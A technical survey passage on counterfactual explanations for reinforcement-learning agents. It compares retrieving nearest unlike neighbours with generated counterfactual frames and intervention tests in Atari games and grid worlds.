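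The same thing happens without exploration if the agent samples its actions from its probabilities. If an agent moves left with probability 60% and right with probability 40%, two identical states can appear in the record with different actions purely by chance. Relabelling each state with its most probable action fixes this too, although a state with probabilities of 51% and 49% still gets a label that suggests a clear preference.

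### The choice hardly matters

Sometimes the agent does prefer a different action in the retrieved state, but the preference does not matter because both actions have the same effect. In Seaquest, as Olson and colleagues note, only one torpedo can be on the screen at a time. While it is in flight, the fire button does nothing, so moving left is the same as moving left while firing. Both earn the same reward, so training does not favour either. The agent's preference depends on whatever its weights happen to be, and a small change anywhere on the screen could reverse it.

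MsPacman has the same problem with walls. The game ignores an attempt to move into one, so in a horizontal corridor, pressing up has the same effect as pressing nothing. Huber and colleagues therefore restricted the target action. In a corridor they asked only for the state in which Pacman would turn round, and at an intersection they picked another available direction at random. They had also removed four diagonal actions whose effect varied with the situation.

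A near-tie causes similar trouble even if the two actions do different things, because any object that affects the margin even slightly can tip the choice. The difference between the two frames may really cause the change in action, but it could be a difference that would never matter when the agent has a clear preference.

No experiment appears to have measured how often these failures occur in retrieved pairs, but the rules of the two games make them likely. They are especially likely when a user accepts any different action, because the nearest unlike neighbour may be a state where the agent presses a useless button.

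The simplest check for a near-tie is to compute the margin in both states. One can require a margin of at least $\tau$ in favour of the original action at the query, and at least $\tau$ in favour of the target action in the retrieved state. The two embeddings must then be at least

$$\frac{2\tau}{\lVert w_a - w_{a'} \rVert_2}$$

apart. A stricter requirement makes the contrast more meaningful but pushes the retrieved state further away, which increases the number of accidental differences. A user therefore has to choose between very similar frames with a trivial contrast and a clear contrast between less similar frames.

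One can test whether two actions have the same effect by saving the game at the query state, trying each action from there and comparing the next few frames. If the frames match, the search should treat the two actions as one and add their probabilities. This can change which action counts as the agent's choice. For example, a Seaquest agent might give 30% to moving left, 30% to moving left while firing and 40% to moving right. Moving right is the most probable single action, but if a torpedo is already in flight, firing has no effect, so the two left actions count as one with a probability of 60%.

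It also helps to select queries where the choice of action matters. Huber and colleagues chose theirs with HIGHLIGHTS-Div, an algorithm that favours states where the expected reward depends strongly on the action. Yeh and colleagues compute a similar quantity, riskiness, from the gap between the best and worst actions. However, two actions can tie even when this gap is large. Both may be excellent while a third is fatal, and a user who asks about the two good ones would learn nothing important.

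### The distance measures the wrong things

As in the two-dimensional example, a search by L2 distance may miss the state with the clearest contrast because of differences that don't affect the action. DreamerV3's neighbours shared backgrounds, which shows that such irrelevant information can strongly influence which states are close. That experiment didn't look for unlike neighbours, so the effect on counterfactuals is again an inference.

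For a single pair, one can calculate the share of the squared distance that lies in the decision directions:

$$q = \frac{\lVert P(z - z') \rVert^2}{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}$$

If $q$ is 0.03, 97% of the squared distance comes from changes that don't affect any of the action probabilities. Some of the visible differences probably come from these changes.

A high value of $q$ isn't always a good sign, because in a collapsed embedding $q$ is close to 1 for every unlike pair. One can detect a collapse by comparing the average distance between states in the record with the same preferred action to the average distance between those with different ones. If the first average is 0.5 and the second is 10, the embedding has mostly sorted the states by action. If they are 9 and 10, it still contains plenty of other information.

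The remedies are the alternative distances described earlier, such as standardised distance or a lower weight on the irrelevant directions. An earlier layer is the better choice for a collapsed embedding, because it is further from the action outputs and may still describe the scene. Comparing the frames returned by several distances also helps test an explanation. If three reasonable distances return frames that all lack the same alien, the alien is a promising explanation. If the frames differ from the query in different ways, the result depends on the choice of distance.

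### The picture leaves out what mattered

The agent may have acted on something the user can't see, such as movement. If the aliens are marching left in one state and right in the other, an agent that aims ahead of them should act differently in the two states, even though the pictures may look the same.

The user study had a partial solution. Participants who clicked on the query state saw a short animation of it and the three steps before it. The counterfactual state had no animation, so participants got some idea of how things were moving only in the query state.

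For an agent with four input frames, the full remedy is to show both states as clips, with the differences highlighted in each frame. This is easy with retrieval because the earlier frames are already in the record, next to the retrieved one. The Space Invaders agent receives a new frame every seven game frames, so each clip covers about a third of a second.

Huber and colleagues kept only the latest frame of each state. To test whether a generated picture changed the agent's action, they gave the agent four copies of it. This is a reasonable shortcut if the latest frame has the most influence, as they believe, but four identical frames show no movement. An action that depends on movement could change or stay the same only because that information is missing.

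The shortcut can, however, serve as a check. If replacing the query's three earlier frames with copies of the latest one changes the agent's action, movement may have mattered. This evidence is only suggestive, because the agent has rarely encountered a frozen game and might behave oddly for that reason alone.

Actions are harder to tell apart when the agent has a memory, because they can depend on something it saw earlier. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) uses a maze in which a green or purple signal appears only at the start, and the agent has to walk to the far end and enter the goal of the same colour. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, might take the same path whatever the colour, then go up at the last junction after a green signal and down after a purple one. The nearest unlike neighbour could then be the same junction,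 reached after the other signal, and a clip of the last four steps would show no difference either.

To check for this, one can swap the agent's memories between the two states. If the agent at the query then chooses the target action, the explanation lies in its history, and the search should return all of it. A goal can also be missing from the display. Gajcin and Dusparic stress that goals and plans influence an agent's actions, so the display should include any goal the agent receives as an input.

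### Features that change together

Even when a pair is close and the contrast is clear, more than one explanation may fit. In Space Invaders, a retrieved state from later in the round usually has fewer aliens, and they are lower and faster. The user can't tell which of these differences changed the action.

The agent's own habits create further links of this kind. A policy determines which situations the agent gets into, so two features may always go together in its experience although the rules of the game don't connect them. Suau and colleagues call the resulting problem policy confounding. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the features of state $s$ that the agent's representation keeps. The policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

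$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or if the same kind of mismatch occurs for the next state. The left side is the reward in the states that the agent actually visits. On the right, someone sets the features in $\Phi(s)$ by hand and allows the rest of the state to take any possible value.

In the maze, a well-trained agent goes up at the start if the signal is green and down if it is purple. From then on, its location reveals the colour, so it no longer needs to remember the signal. At the green goal, the left side is always +1. But an agent placed at the green goal may have seen either signal, so the right side can be +1 or −1.

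To see whether agents adopt this habit, Suau and colleagues trained them in the ordinary maze and tested them in one with a patch of ice that pushed them from one path to the other. They used PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's recent experience. At first, performance improved in both mazes. Once the agents had settled on their two paths, it declined in the icy maze, because they chose the goal by their location instead of the signal.

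Variety in the training data mattered. Agents trained with DQN, a method that reuses old experience, did well on the ice when they kept the last 100,000 steps but got worse when they kept only 10,000. Replacing 20% of the actions with random ones prevented the decline for PPO in this maze but wasn't enough in another environment. All the environments were small grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic settings, though they cite earlier reports of agents that relied on timers or on their own posture.

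The Key2Door task described in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) illustrates this effect on retrieval. The task is a corridor with locations 0 to 6, a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent can see its location and whether it has the key. It always starts at location 2, fetches the key and walks back past its starting point to the door. Because it visits locations 3 to 6 only with the key, it can learn to walk towards the door there without checking whether it has the key. An agent that has learned this tries to open the door even when it starts next to it without the key.

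Suppose we ask why the agent, holding the key, moves right towards the door at location 5. In the record of its usual trips, it moves left only at locations 1 and 2, on its way to fetch the key, so the nearest unlike neighbour is location 2 without the key. The pair differs in both location and key, and most people would guess that the key is the reason. But we would retrieve the same pair whether the agent at location 5 checks for the key or relies on its location, and in the second case the guess is wrong.

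A query at location 2 makes the error even more tempting. There the agent moves right with the key and left without it, so the search can return a pair in which only the key differs. A user could correctly conclude that the agent attends to the key at location 2, then wrongly assume that it also does so at location 5.

These pairs are derived from the rules of Key2Door, not from a retrieval experiment. A direct check is to count the recorded states in which one feature differs from the query and the other matches it. If there are none, no choice of distance can separate the two features.

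This count should also include like neighbours, which are states where the agent takes the same action. A state at location 5 without the key would show whether the key matters there. It matters if the agent went left and doesn't if the agent went right.

Exploration produces such states. With random actions on 20% of steps and two possible directions, the agent starts one game in ten with a random step to the right, which takes it to location 3 without the key. An agent that relies on its location will then continue towards the door and pass through location 5 without any more random steps. An agent that checks for the key will turn back, and needs two more random steps to reach location 5. Exploratory steps therefore lead to combinations of location and key that the agent's usual play never produces, which is another reason to relabel these steps instead of deleting them.

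The record can come from games started in unusual positions, or from games played by a person or an earlier version of the agent, instead of the agent's own play. Running the current agent's network on those states gives their embeddings and preferred actions. The states may be unfamiliar to the agent, so its actions there might not reflect how it behaves in normal play.

Training can also make such habits less likely. Policy-gradient methods often weight each action by its advantage, which is how much better it did than the average for that state. Suau proves that, when the average covers all states with the same representation, the advantage is proportional to

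$$1 - P^{\pi}(s, a \mid \Phi(s))$$

This formula uses the probability of the particular state and action, given the features the representation keeps. Rare combinations, such as being near the door without the key, therefore get more weight. In Suau's three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped with unfamiliar paths, unlike agents trained with plain action values.

The Space Invaders agent was also trained with advantages, which may make it less prone to these habits, though PPO normally uses advantages too and still failed in the icy maze. Suau found that details such as the batch size can greatly affect what an agent learns to rely on. Even if an agent has no such habits, some features nearly always change together in its recorded data.

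### Diagnosing a pair

Two almost identical frames with different actions can result from a random action, a near-tie or missing information. Running the action head on both states helps distinguish these causes. If it scores the query's action highest in both, the action recorded for the retrieved state was random. If it favours different actions by tiny margins, the actions are nearly tied. If both margins are large, the difference probably comes from information that the frames don't show.

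| Condition | Symptom | Check | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close state | Many objects differ at once | Search a tenth of the games and compare the distances | Experiments with games and tables |
| Random action | The agent prefers the query's action in both states | Run the action head on the retrieved state | Calculation, plus an experiment on cleaning a generator's data |
| Unimportant choice | Tiny margins, or two actions with the same effect | Compute both margins and try both actions from a saved game | Argument from the rules of the games |
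| Unsuitable distance | Other reasonable distances return frames with different changes | Calculate $q$ and compare distances within and between actions | Argument, plus experiments on what neighbours share |
| Missing information | Pictures match but both margins are large | View clips, freeze the input or exchange memories | Argument from what the agent receives |
| Linked features | The same features change together in every pair | Count recorded states where only one of them differs | Experiments on agents in grid worlds, argument for retrieval |

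## Do generated counterfactuals avoid these failures?

A generative model can create a state close to the query even if the agent never visited one, so unlike retrieval, it doesn't need a close match in the recorded data. But the generated image may show a state the game could never produce, and the agent may not choose the target action when given that image.

### Redrawing a frame with other action probabilities

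Olson and colleagues start with an encoder $E$, which compresses the query frame to 16 numbers. A generator $G$ then redraws the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. During training, the two networks learn to reproduce the original frame by minimising

$$\lVert G(E(s), \pi(A(s))) - s \rVert_2^2$$

This isn't enough, because the 16 numbers can describe the whole frame by themselves. In early experiments $G$ learned to ignore the action probabilities, so changing them had no effect on the picture. Olson and colleagues therefore added a discriminator $D$, a network that learns to predict the action probabilities from $E(s)$. A second term in the encoder's training objective works against it:

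$$-\lambda\, H(D(E(s)))$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, so the term is smallest when the discriminator's prediction is spread evenly over the actions. Once $E(s)$ contains little information about the action, $G$ can get the action-related parts of the frame only from the probabilities.

Low values of the weight $\lambda$ give changes to the picture that are nearly invisible, and high values give distorted frames. Olson and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 50 for most agents but to 100 for the blind agent in their user study, to make its changes easier to see. Like the largest-change rule for target actions, this setting may have helped participants find the flaw.

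The next step is to choose new action probabilities. It is safer to take them from a nearby embedding that leads to the target action than to set that action's probability to 1, because the agent rarely produces a probability of 1 and $G$ may generate an unrealistic frame from it. Many points in the embedding space correspond to no realistic state, so Olson and colleagues train a Wasserstein autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses the embedding to 128 numbers and restores it. Its training objective also shapes the compressed space so that small moves within it tend to lead to realistic embeddings. When the agent acted on restored embeddings instead of the originals, its average score stayed the same.

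With $E_w$ as the compressing network and $D_w$ as the restoring one, the search for a counterfactual minimises

$$\lVert z_w - E_w(A(s)) \rVert_2^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(D_w(z_w), a')\big)$$

The first term keeps the compressed point $z_w$ near the query. The second falls as the target action $a'$ becomes more probable, from −0.7 at a probability of 50% to −4.6 at 99%. Gradient descent starts at the query's point and moves $z_w$ in small steps that reduce the sum of the two terms. The network $D_w$ turns the final point into an embedding, the action head turns that embedding into probabilities, and $G$ generates the counterfactual from these probabilities and the original $E(s)$.

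The search aims for the target action at the restored embedding, but the procedure never runs the finished frame through the agent. The only information the frame receives from the new embedding is its action probabilities.

In one variant, Olson and colleagues skipped the search and edited the probabilities by hand, raising the target action's probability just above the chosen action's. The example images were as good as those made with the search and showed a small but meaningful change. The encoder and discriminator therefore seem to matter more for image quality than the search does.

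### How real the frames looked

Thirty people who weren't experts in machine learning played Space Invaders for five minutes, then rated 30 frames on a scale from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Ten frames came from the game, ten from the full generator, and ten from a reduced version that generated frames directly from the agent's embedding, without the encoder, discriminator or autoencoder. The average ratings were 4.97 for the real frames, 4.00 for the full generator and 1.93 for the reduced version.

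Olson and colleagues report no significant difference between the real and generated frames (p = 0.458), but this doesn't show that they looked equally real. The p-value is also surprisingly high for a gap of almost a full point. If the test compared each person's average ratings, a p-value this high would require a few people to rate the generated frames as much less real and most others to rate them as slightly more real.

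Most of the visible faults were minor, such as blur. More seriously, bullets sometimes vanished, because a bullet covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error. Olson and colleagues reduced this problem by ignoring errors of up to two brightness levels out of 255, which stops the easy background pixels from dominating training. In Seaquest, one generated frame contained two submarines, although no training frame did. Saulières shows a Ms Pacman counterfactual in which the agent supposedly moves left but Ms Pacman is missing.

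### Treating each action as a kind of image

Huber and colleagues replaced this design with a simpler one, GANterfactual-RL. They adapted StarGAN, a method for translating images from one category to another, such as turning a horse into a zebra without changing the field behind it. Here each category contains the frames in which the agent chooses a particular action. The generator receives a frame and a target action, and training combines three goals:

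- **Realism.** A discriminator learns to tell real frames from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce frames that the discriminator accepts as real.
- **Target action.** The discriminator also learns to predict the agent's action from real frames. The generator's error falls when the discriminator predicts the target action for a generated frame.
- **Similarity.** Translating a frame to the target action and then back to the original action should restore it. The error is $\lVert s - G(G(s, a'), a) \rVert_1$, where $a$ is the original action.

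The generator needs only recorded frames and actions, so it works even without access to the agent's embedding. Once trained, it produces a counterfactual in a single pass, without gradient descent.

Huber and colleagues compared the two generators on three Pacman agents with different rewards and on the normal and blind Space Invaders agents. In the table, sparsity is the share of pixel values that stayed exactly the same.

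| Agent | Validity, earlier generator | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Sparsity, earlier generator | Sparsity, GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, default rewards | 28% | 59% | 33% | 73% |
| Pacman, rewarded for power pills | 20% | 49% | 32% | 70% |
| Pacman, rewarded for surviving | 20% | 46% | 32% | 45% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% | 89% | 97% |
| Space Invaders, blind | 17% | 53% | 94% | 96% |

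The earlier generator produces valid counterfactuals about as often as chance would. If the agent's action in the generated picture were unrelated to the requested action, and every action were requested equally often, the two would match one time in six in Space Invaders and one time in five in Pacman. GANterfactual-RL does clearly better, but discarding its failures would leave between 30% and 54% of requests without an explanation.

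Some of the remaining failures occur because the generator learns from the discriminator's prediction of the agent's action, which can differ from what the agent would do. Others may occur because the test input is frozen, with one frame copied four times. Repeating the test with four copies of an unaltered frame would show how often freezing alone changes the action.

### What people learned from pictures that rarely worked

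The earlier generator raised the share of participants who identified the blind agent from 57% to 90%, although its validity for that agent was only 17% in the later test. Huber and colleagues suggest that it is good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged, even when it fails to change the action.

This is plausible, because the blind agent's action probabilities have little to do with where the ship is, so the generator is unlikely to move the ship when they change. Participants could therefore learn something true about how the agent generally plays from a picture that was wrong about the query. If the 17% also applies to the pictures in the study, someone who concluded from one picture that the agent would have moved right if a certain alien were missing would usually have been mistaken. It may not apply, because those pictures used the target action that required the largest change.

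Huber and colleagues gave people the harder task of working out the strategies of the three Pacman agents. For each agent, participants saw five important states and chose up to two objects that they thought mattered most to its strategy. Each correct answer earned one point, for a maximum of three. One group saw only the original states, while the other two could also move a slider that gradually turned each state into a generated counterfactual.

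| Group | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 |
| Earlier generator | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

The GANterfactual-RL group did significantly better than the group with no counterfactuals (p = 0.001) and the group with the earlier generator (p = 0.038). The benefit of the earlier generator is less certain. Huber and colleagues predicted that it would mislead people, and their one-sided test of this gave p = 0.953. A test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.05, but they had not planned one.

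Exclusions may account for part of the improvement. Each group began with 30 people, and the researchers removed seven from the GANterfactual-RL group, two from the group with the earlier generator and none from the control group. People could be excluded for never looking at the counterfactuals, a criterion that couldn't apply to the control group. The people who remained in the GANterfactual-RL group may have been more conscientious on average.

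Participants also chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. Neither generator improved these choices. Huber and colleagues note that the task requires knowledge of both Pacman and the agents. An aggressive agent can score many points by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that an agent that survives longer also scores more.

User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a generator works. People who saw counterfactuals from the earlier generator were less satisfied than those who saw none (3.20 against 3.77 out of 5 on the first task), even though they scored higher on average. Some participants in both counterfactual groups complained about artefacts. In *ACTER* (2024), users preferred counterfactual sequences of actions to simpler explanations but did not become better at diagnosing failures.

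### Starting from a retrieved state

Retrieval and generation can also work together. Yeh and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses an observation to a short vector and reconstructs it. They also trained it to predict outcomes from that vector, such as the agent's expected reward or confidence. To explain a state, they retrieve its nearest unlike neighbour, compress both states to vectors $z_q$ and $z_n$, and move along the line between them:

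$$z_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\, z_q + \alpha\, z_n$$

They increase $\alpha$ from 0 and stop as soon as the predicted outcome has changed enough. The decoded result should contain fewer accidental differences than the retrieved neighbour, because it lies only part of the way to that neighbour. If the outcome changes only at $\alpha = 1$, the method does not improve on the neighbour.

Their other method follows the gradient of the predicted outcome for up to 1,000 steps, without needing a neighbour. Both methods also adjust the vector to make the decoded state more plausible, using the fact that an autoencoder tends to reconstruct familiar scenes more accurately than strange ones. The reconstruction error also serves as an anomaly score, which is lower for more plausible states.

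| Environment | Method | Distance from query | Anomaly score | Queries with a valid result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | Retrieval | 1.28 | 0.11 | 100% |
| | Interpolation | 0.86 | 0.07 | 50% |
| | Gradient search | 0.99 | 0.31 | 98% |
| Canniballs | Retrieval | 1,755 | 0.00 | 67% |
| | Interpolation | 5.5 | 0.20 | 67% |
| | Gradient search | 19 | 12.6 | 99% |
| StarCraft II | Retrieval | 1,746 | 7.5 | 100% |
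| | Interpolation | 1,235 | 30 | 67% |
| | Gradient search | 83 | 34 | 97% |

In Canniballs, interpolation removed nearly all of the distance and made the states only slightly more anomalous. In StarCraft II, it removed only 29% of the distance on average and made the states four times as anomalous. Gradient search found a valid counterfactual for almost every query, usually much closer than the retrieved one, but its states were the least plausible in all three environments.

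Gradient search did worse when Yeh and colleagues trained the autoencoder only to reconstruct StarCraft II observations and added the outcome predictors afterwards. It succeeded on 81% of queries instead of 97%, and the number of clearly anomalous scenes rose from 46 to 107. The plausibility adjustment cut the number of anomalous scenes from 20 to 4 for interpolation, but only from 48 to 46 for gradient search.

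The validity figures for the two generative methods are probably too high. They are based on the autoencoder's own predictions of whether the outcome had changed, and the agent was not run on the new states. The predictor's mean squared error was below 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, which allows a typical error of up to about 0.3. A change in confidence had to be at least 0.5 to count as valid. A search that stops when the predicted change counts as valid will also tend to find states where the prediction is wrong.

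### Comparing the methods

The figures below come from different games and tests, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | Validity | Visible closeness | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% with relabelled actions, if a suitable state exists | Often poor | Real frames | A large record, then up to seconds per query |
| Earlier generator | 17–28% | Good by design | Rated 4.00, against 4.97 for real frames | Training, then 0.02–6 seconds per picture |
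| GANterfactual-RL | 46–70% | Better than the earlier generator | Some visible artefacts | Training, then about 0.01 seconds per picture |
| Interpolation | 50–67%, according to its own predictor | Between very good and poor | Depends strongly on the environment | Training plus a record |

Both image generators avoid the problem of random recorded actions, but so does retrieval from a relabelled record.

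Generated counterfactuals can still explain choices that don't matter. For example, a generator can draw a difference between two Seaquest actions that have the same effect. Both image generators also draw a single frame, which can't show movement.

Features that always change together are a problem for generators too, because generators learn from the same kind of record. In the usual record of the Key2Door task, every example of moving left shows the agent near the start without the key. If someone asks for a state in which the agent at location 5 would move left, a generator trained on this record is likely to change both the location and the key, which gives the same misleading comparison as retrieval. This is an inference from the training data, not a reported result.

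### Newer generators

In *SAFE-RL*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) use a saliency map to select the pixels the generator should change. The map covers the agent's sequence of recent frames, so it can reflect information missing from the latest one. They tested the method on automated driving and on Pong, Pacman and Space Invaders. Confining the changes to influential regions should reduce accidental differences, but an error in the saliency map could cause the generator to leave an important object unchanged.

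Singh and colleagues generate the counterfactual with a reverse world model. While an ordinary world model predicts what follows an action, theirs works backwards from the action the user expected to a preceding state in which the agent would have taken it.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) presents a toolkit that extends GANterfactual-RL from images to tables of numbers. It compares the method with three versions of RACCER, which searches through reachable states, on a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations and 38 features. All four methods produced a counterfactual for 99% of the queries. However, any different action counted. An action consisted of a source station, a destination and a number of bikes, which gives about 250 combinations, and moving one more bike was enough. The result therefore doesn't show that GANterfactual-RL's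 validity has risen from 70% to 99%.

Only 82% of the states GANterfactual-RL generated were plausible, compared with 100% for RACCER. The rest broke basic rules, for example by putting more bikes at a station than it can hold. GANterfactual-RL also changed 69% of the features on average, while the version of RACCER that changed the fewest changed 31%. GANterfactual-RL was faster, taking less than a millisecond per counterfactual against RACCER's 35 to 191 seconds. But it first needed about 50,000 seconds of training, so it saves time over the fastest version of RACCER only after about 1,400 explanations.

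Work on image classifiers has moved further. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, generate images directly from the classifier's embedding. They treat the decision boundary as a mirror and move the embedding straight towards it. In the notation used here for agents, with a decision margin $m$ and $w = w_a - w_{a'}$, the path is

$$z_k = z - 2k\,\frac{m}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

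At $k = 0.5$ the two actions are equally probable, and at $k = 1$ the margin is as large as at the start but favours the target action. In the two-dimensional example, the path runs from (1.0, 0.0) through (0.5, 0.0) to (0.0, 0.0), so $y$, which has no effect on the decision, never changes. This path is the shortest route across the boundary and doesn't depend on which states a record contains.

To make each generated image match its intended embedding, Chowdhury and colleagues run the image back through the classifier during training and penalise the generator if the resulting probabilities or embedding differ from the intended ones. Olson and colleagues' generator has no such check. When Chowdhury and colleagues also penalised every pixel difference from the original, their generator learned to add invisible noise that changed the classification, so they replaced this penalty with one that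 makes distances between images roughly proportional to distances between embeddings.

Many recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a realistic image by removing the noise in many small steps. *FiRe* (2026) describes an early example, DiME, which uses the classifier's gradients to steer these steps towards the target class. DiME therefore uses the model being explained, whereas GANterfactual-RL learns from a discriminator that imitates that model.

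Diffusion methods have been slow and often changed more of the image than necessary. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) restricts the changes to regions relevant to the decision and reports being over 30 times faster than its baseline. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses a mask, which lets relevant regions change freely and holds the rest of the image to the original.

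No one appears to have published a diffusion model built to explain an agent's choice of action. *Look Back* (2026) uses a similar technique, generating counterfactual frames of the game Chrome Dino with a diffusion model. However, it varies the action to predict what would have followed, and uses the predictions to train better policies. It shows that a diffusion model can learn to draw a simple game well enough for that purpose. To explain the Space Invaders agent, a diffusion model would have to draw four consecutive frames that are consistent with each other, because misplacing a bullet in one frame would change its apparent speed.

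## How can a conclusion from a counterfactual be tested?

Suppose a retrieved counterfactual differs from the query in three ways: a bullet has moved, four aliens are missing and a barrier has more holes. The pair shows that the agent acts differently when all three change at once, but not whether the bullet alone would have been enough or whether two of the changes had to occur together. Any combination of the differences could be the explanation, so three differences allow seven explanations and ten allow 1,023. A generated counterfactual has the same limitation if it changes more than one thing in the picture.

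The pair can therefore only provide hypotheses about what caused the choice. Testing one requires changing a single thing, leaving the rest as it was and running the agent again.

### Changing the game to test a saliency map

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, developed this kind of experiment for saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and found 11 that used such maps to support claims about agents, 46 claims in all. Only three of these claims came with further experimental evidence.

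Their protocol first states the claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. The experimenter then changes the named objects in the game's internal state, and the game draws the new frame. They used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which every object is adjustable. Saliency methods usually blur or mask pixels instead, which can produce images the game never would, and a network may respond to those unpredictably.

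Atrey and colleagues also warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which accidentally change something else that matters. For example, teleporting the player to test the effect of its position also changes its distance from every enemy.

The researchers tested three claims on agents trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, including the popular claim that Breakout agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. In the original frame, the tunnel was highly salient. If aiming at the tunnel explained this, the saliency should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right. It didn't return to the original pattern when the ball and paddle were moved left as well. This is good evidence against using the saliency map to support the claim. But the researchers didn't measure where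 the agent hit the ball, so the agent might still aim at some tunnels.

The second claim was about Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player. This suggested that the agent used the score to tell where it was on its usual route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. Each change affected the agent's rewards, typically because the agent died early, so it depended on the score. Yet the saliency of the score stayed almost the same, and changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The saliency map correctly identified the score as relevant but showed little about how much a particular change would matter.

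The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. Atrey and colleagues reported no substantial relationship, either in 1,000 recorded frames or after moving the enemies. But for one of the five enemies, saliency did fall with distance in the recorded frames (slope −0.008, p < 0.001). After the intervention, the slope was −0.011, but the estimate was very noisy (p = 0.75), so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the one in the recorded frames.

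### Later experiments and their controls

Later studies have used the same logic, mostly by measuring how an agent's score changes after an edit. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) compared four training algorithms on Breakout. In agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN, about 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which together covered about as many pixels as the bricks, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

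Recolouring the score and wall is a useful control, because an agent might fail after any unfamiliar change to the screen. The DQN agents' failure was specific to the bricks.

An edit can also make the game harder. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) sets one feature at a time to an unusual value in important states and lets the agent continue from there. If the agent does badly, it may have relied on a correlation that the edit broke, or the edit may have made its goal unreachable. To distinguish the two, *ReCCoVER* trains additional policies that each receive only some of the features. If one of these does much better than the original agent in the same altered situation, the goal was still reachable and the original agent probably relied on the wrong features.

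Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used people as the control. They altered 15 Atari games in ways meant to make them easier or leave their difficulty unchanged, and over 120 people played both versions. People's scores rose in 13 of the games. Agents that play directly from pixels scored much lower in most of the 15, and even IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half of its performance in 10. SCoBots, which choose actions based on a list of objects and their properties, did better, losing less than 30% in nine games.

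An example from Blüml and colleagues shows why this matters for interpreting pictures. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, and earlier experiments found that agents use the paddle to estimate the ball's height. Saliency maps still look sensible, because they highlight the ball and both paddles. Blüml and colleagues can separate the paddle's movement from the ball's by freezing the opponent while the ball approaches the agent. Retrieval would have trouble finding frames that separate them, because the two move together in ordinary play.

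*HackAtari* (2024) describes how to make these edits to the original Atari games, whose source code isn't public, by overwriting the memory cells that hold an object's position, colour or visibility. The current collection has over 224 variations, including one that shifts the barriers in Space Invaders by one or three pixels. This edit could show whether an agent depends on the barriers' usual location, which no recorded frame could show.

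### Testing a retrieved pair

The protocol also works for a retrieved pair if we measure the agent's preference between the two actions instead of a saliency map or a score over a whole game. This change also removes most of the worry about difficulty, because the test only concerns what the agent would do in this state.

Let $s$ be the query state, where the agent chooses $a$, and let $s'$ be the retrieved state, where it chooses $a'$. Let $s_{j \leftarrow s'}$ be the query state with only object $j$ changed to its condition in $s'$. The effect of the object is the resulting fall in the decision margin:

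$$\Delta_j = m(s) - m(s_{j \leftarrow s'})$$

If $\Delta_j$ is larger than $m(s)$, the agent now prefers $a'$ to $a$. A smaller positive value means the object had some influence but not enough to reverse the preference by itself.

A test could proceed as follows:

1. List the objects that differ between the two states and write down which one should matter.
2. Change that object alone in the query state, and record the margin and the chosen action.
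3. Make the opposite change in the retrieved state, giving the object its condition from the query.
4. Change an object that shouldn't matter by a similar amount, as a control.

Removing features from the retrieved state, as well as adding them to the query, reveals causes that work only in combination. Suppose an agent dodges only when a bullet is overhead and the barrier above it has a hole. The query has neither feature and the retrieved state has both. Adding just one to the query changes nothing, so a tester who stopped there could wrongly conclude that neither matters. But removing either one from the retrieved state stops the agent from dodging.

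For the Space Invaders agent, the edit has to appear consistently in all four input frames. The tester can load a saved game from before the earliest frame, make the edit there and replay the same actions. The tester then needs to check that the edit didn't cause another event during the replay, such as a bullet hitting an alien it would have missed.

This test would quickly expose the ship-blind agent, whose margin would stay exactly the same when only the ship moved.

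### Copying features from the unlike neighbour

When a state is a short list of features, a program can run these tests. The algorithms *NICE* and *DisCERN* do this for classifiers of tabular data. Both start with the query and copy values from its nearest unlike neighbour until the decision changes.

*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) uses a greedy search. In each round, it tries copying each feature that still differs from the neighbour, one at a time, and keeps the copy with the highest reward. In the simplest version, the reward is how far the copy moves the model's score towards the other class. Other versions divide this by the distance added or favour changes that make the case more plausible. The search stops as soon as the class changes. It always succeeds, because copying every feature produces the neighbour itself, which the model already places in the other class.

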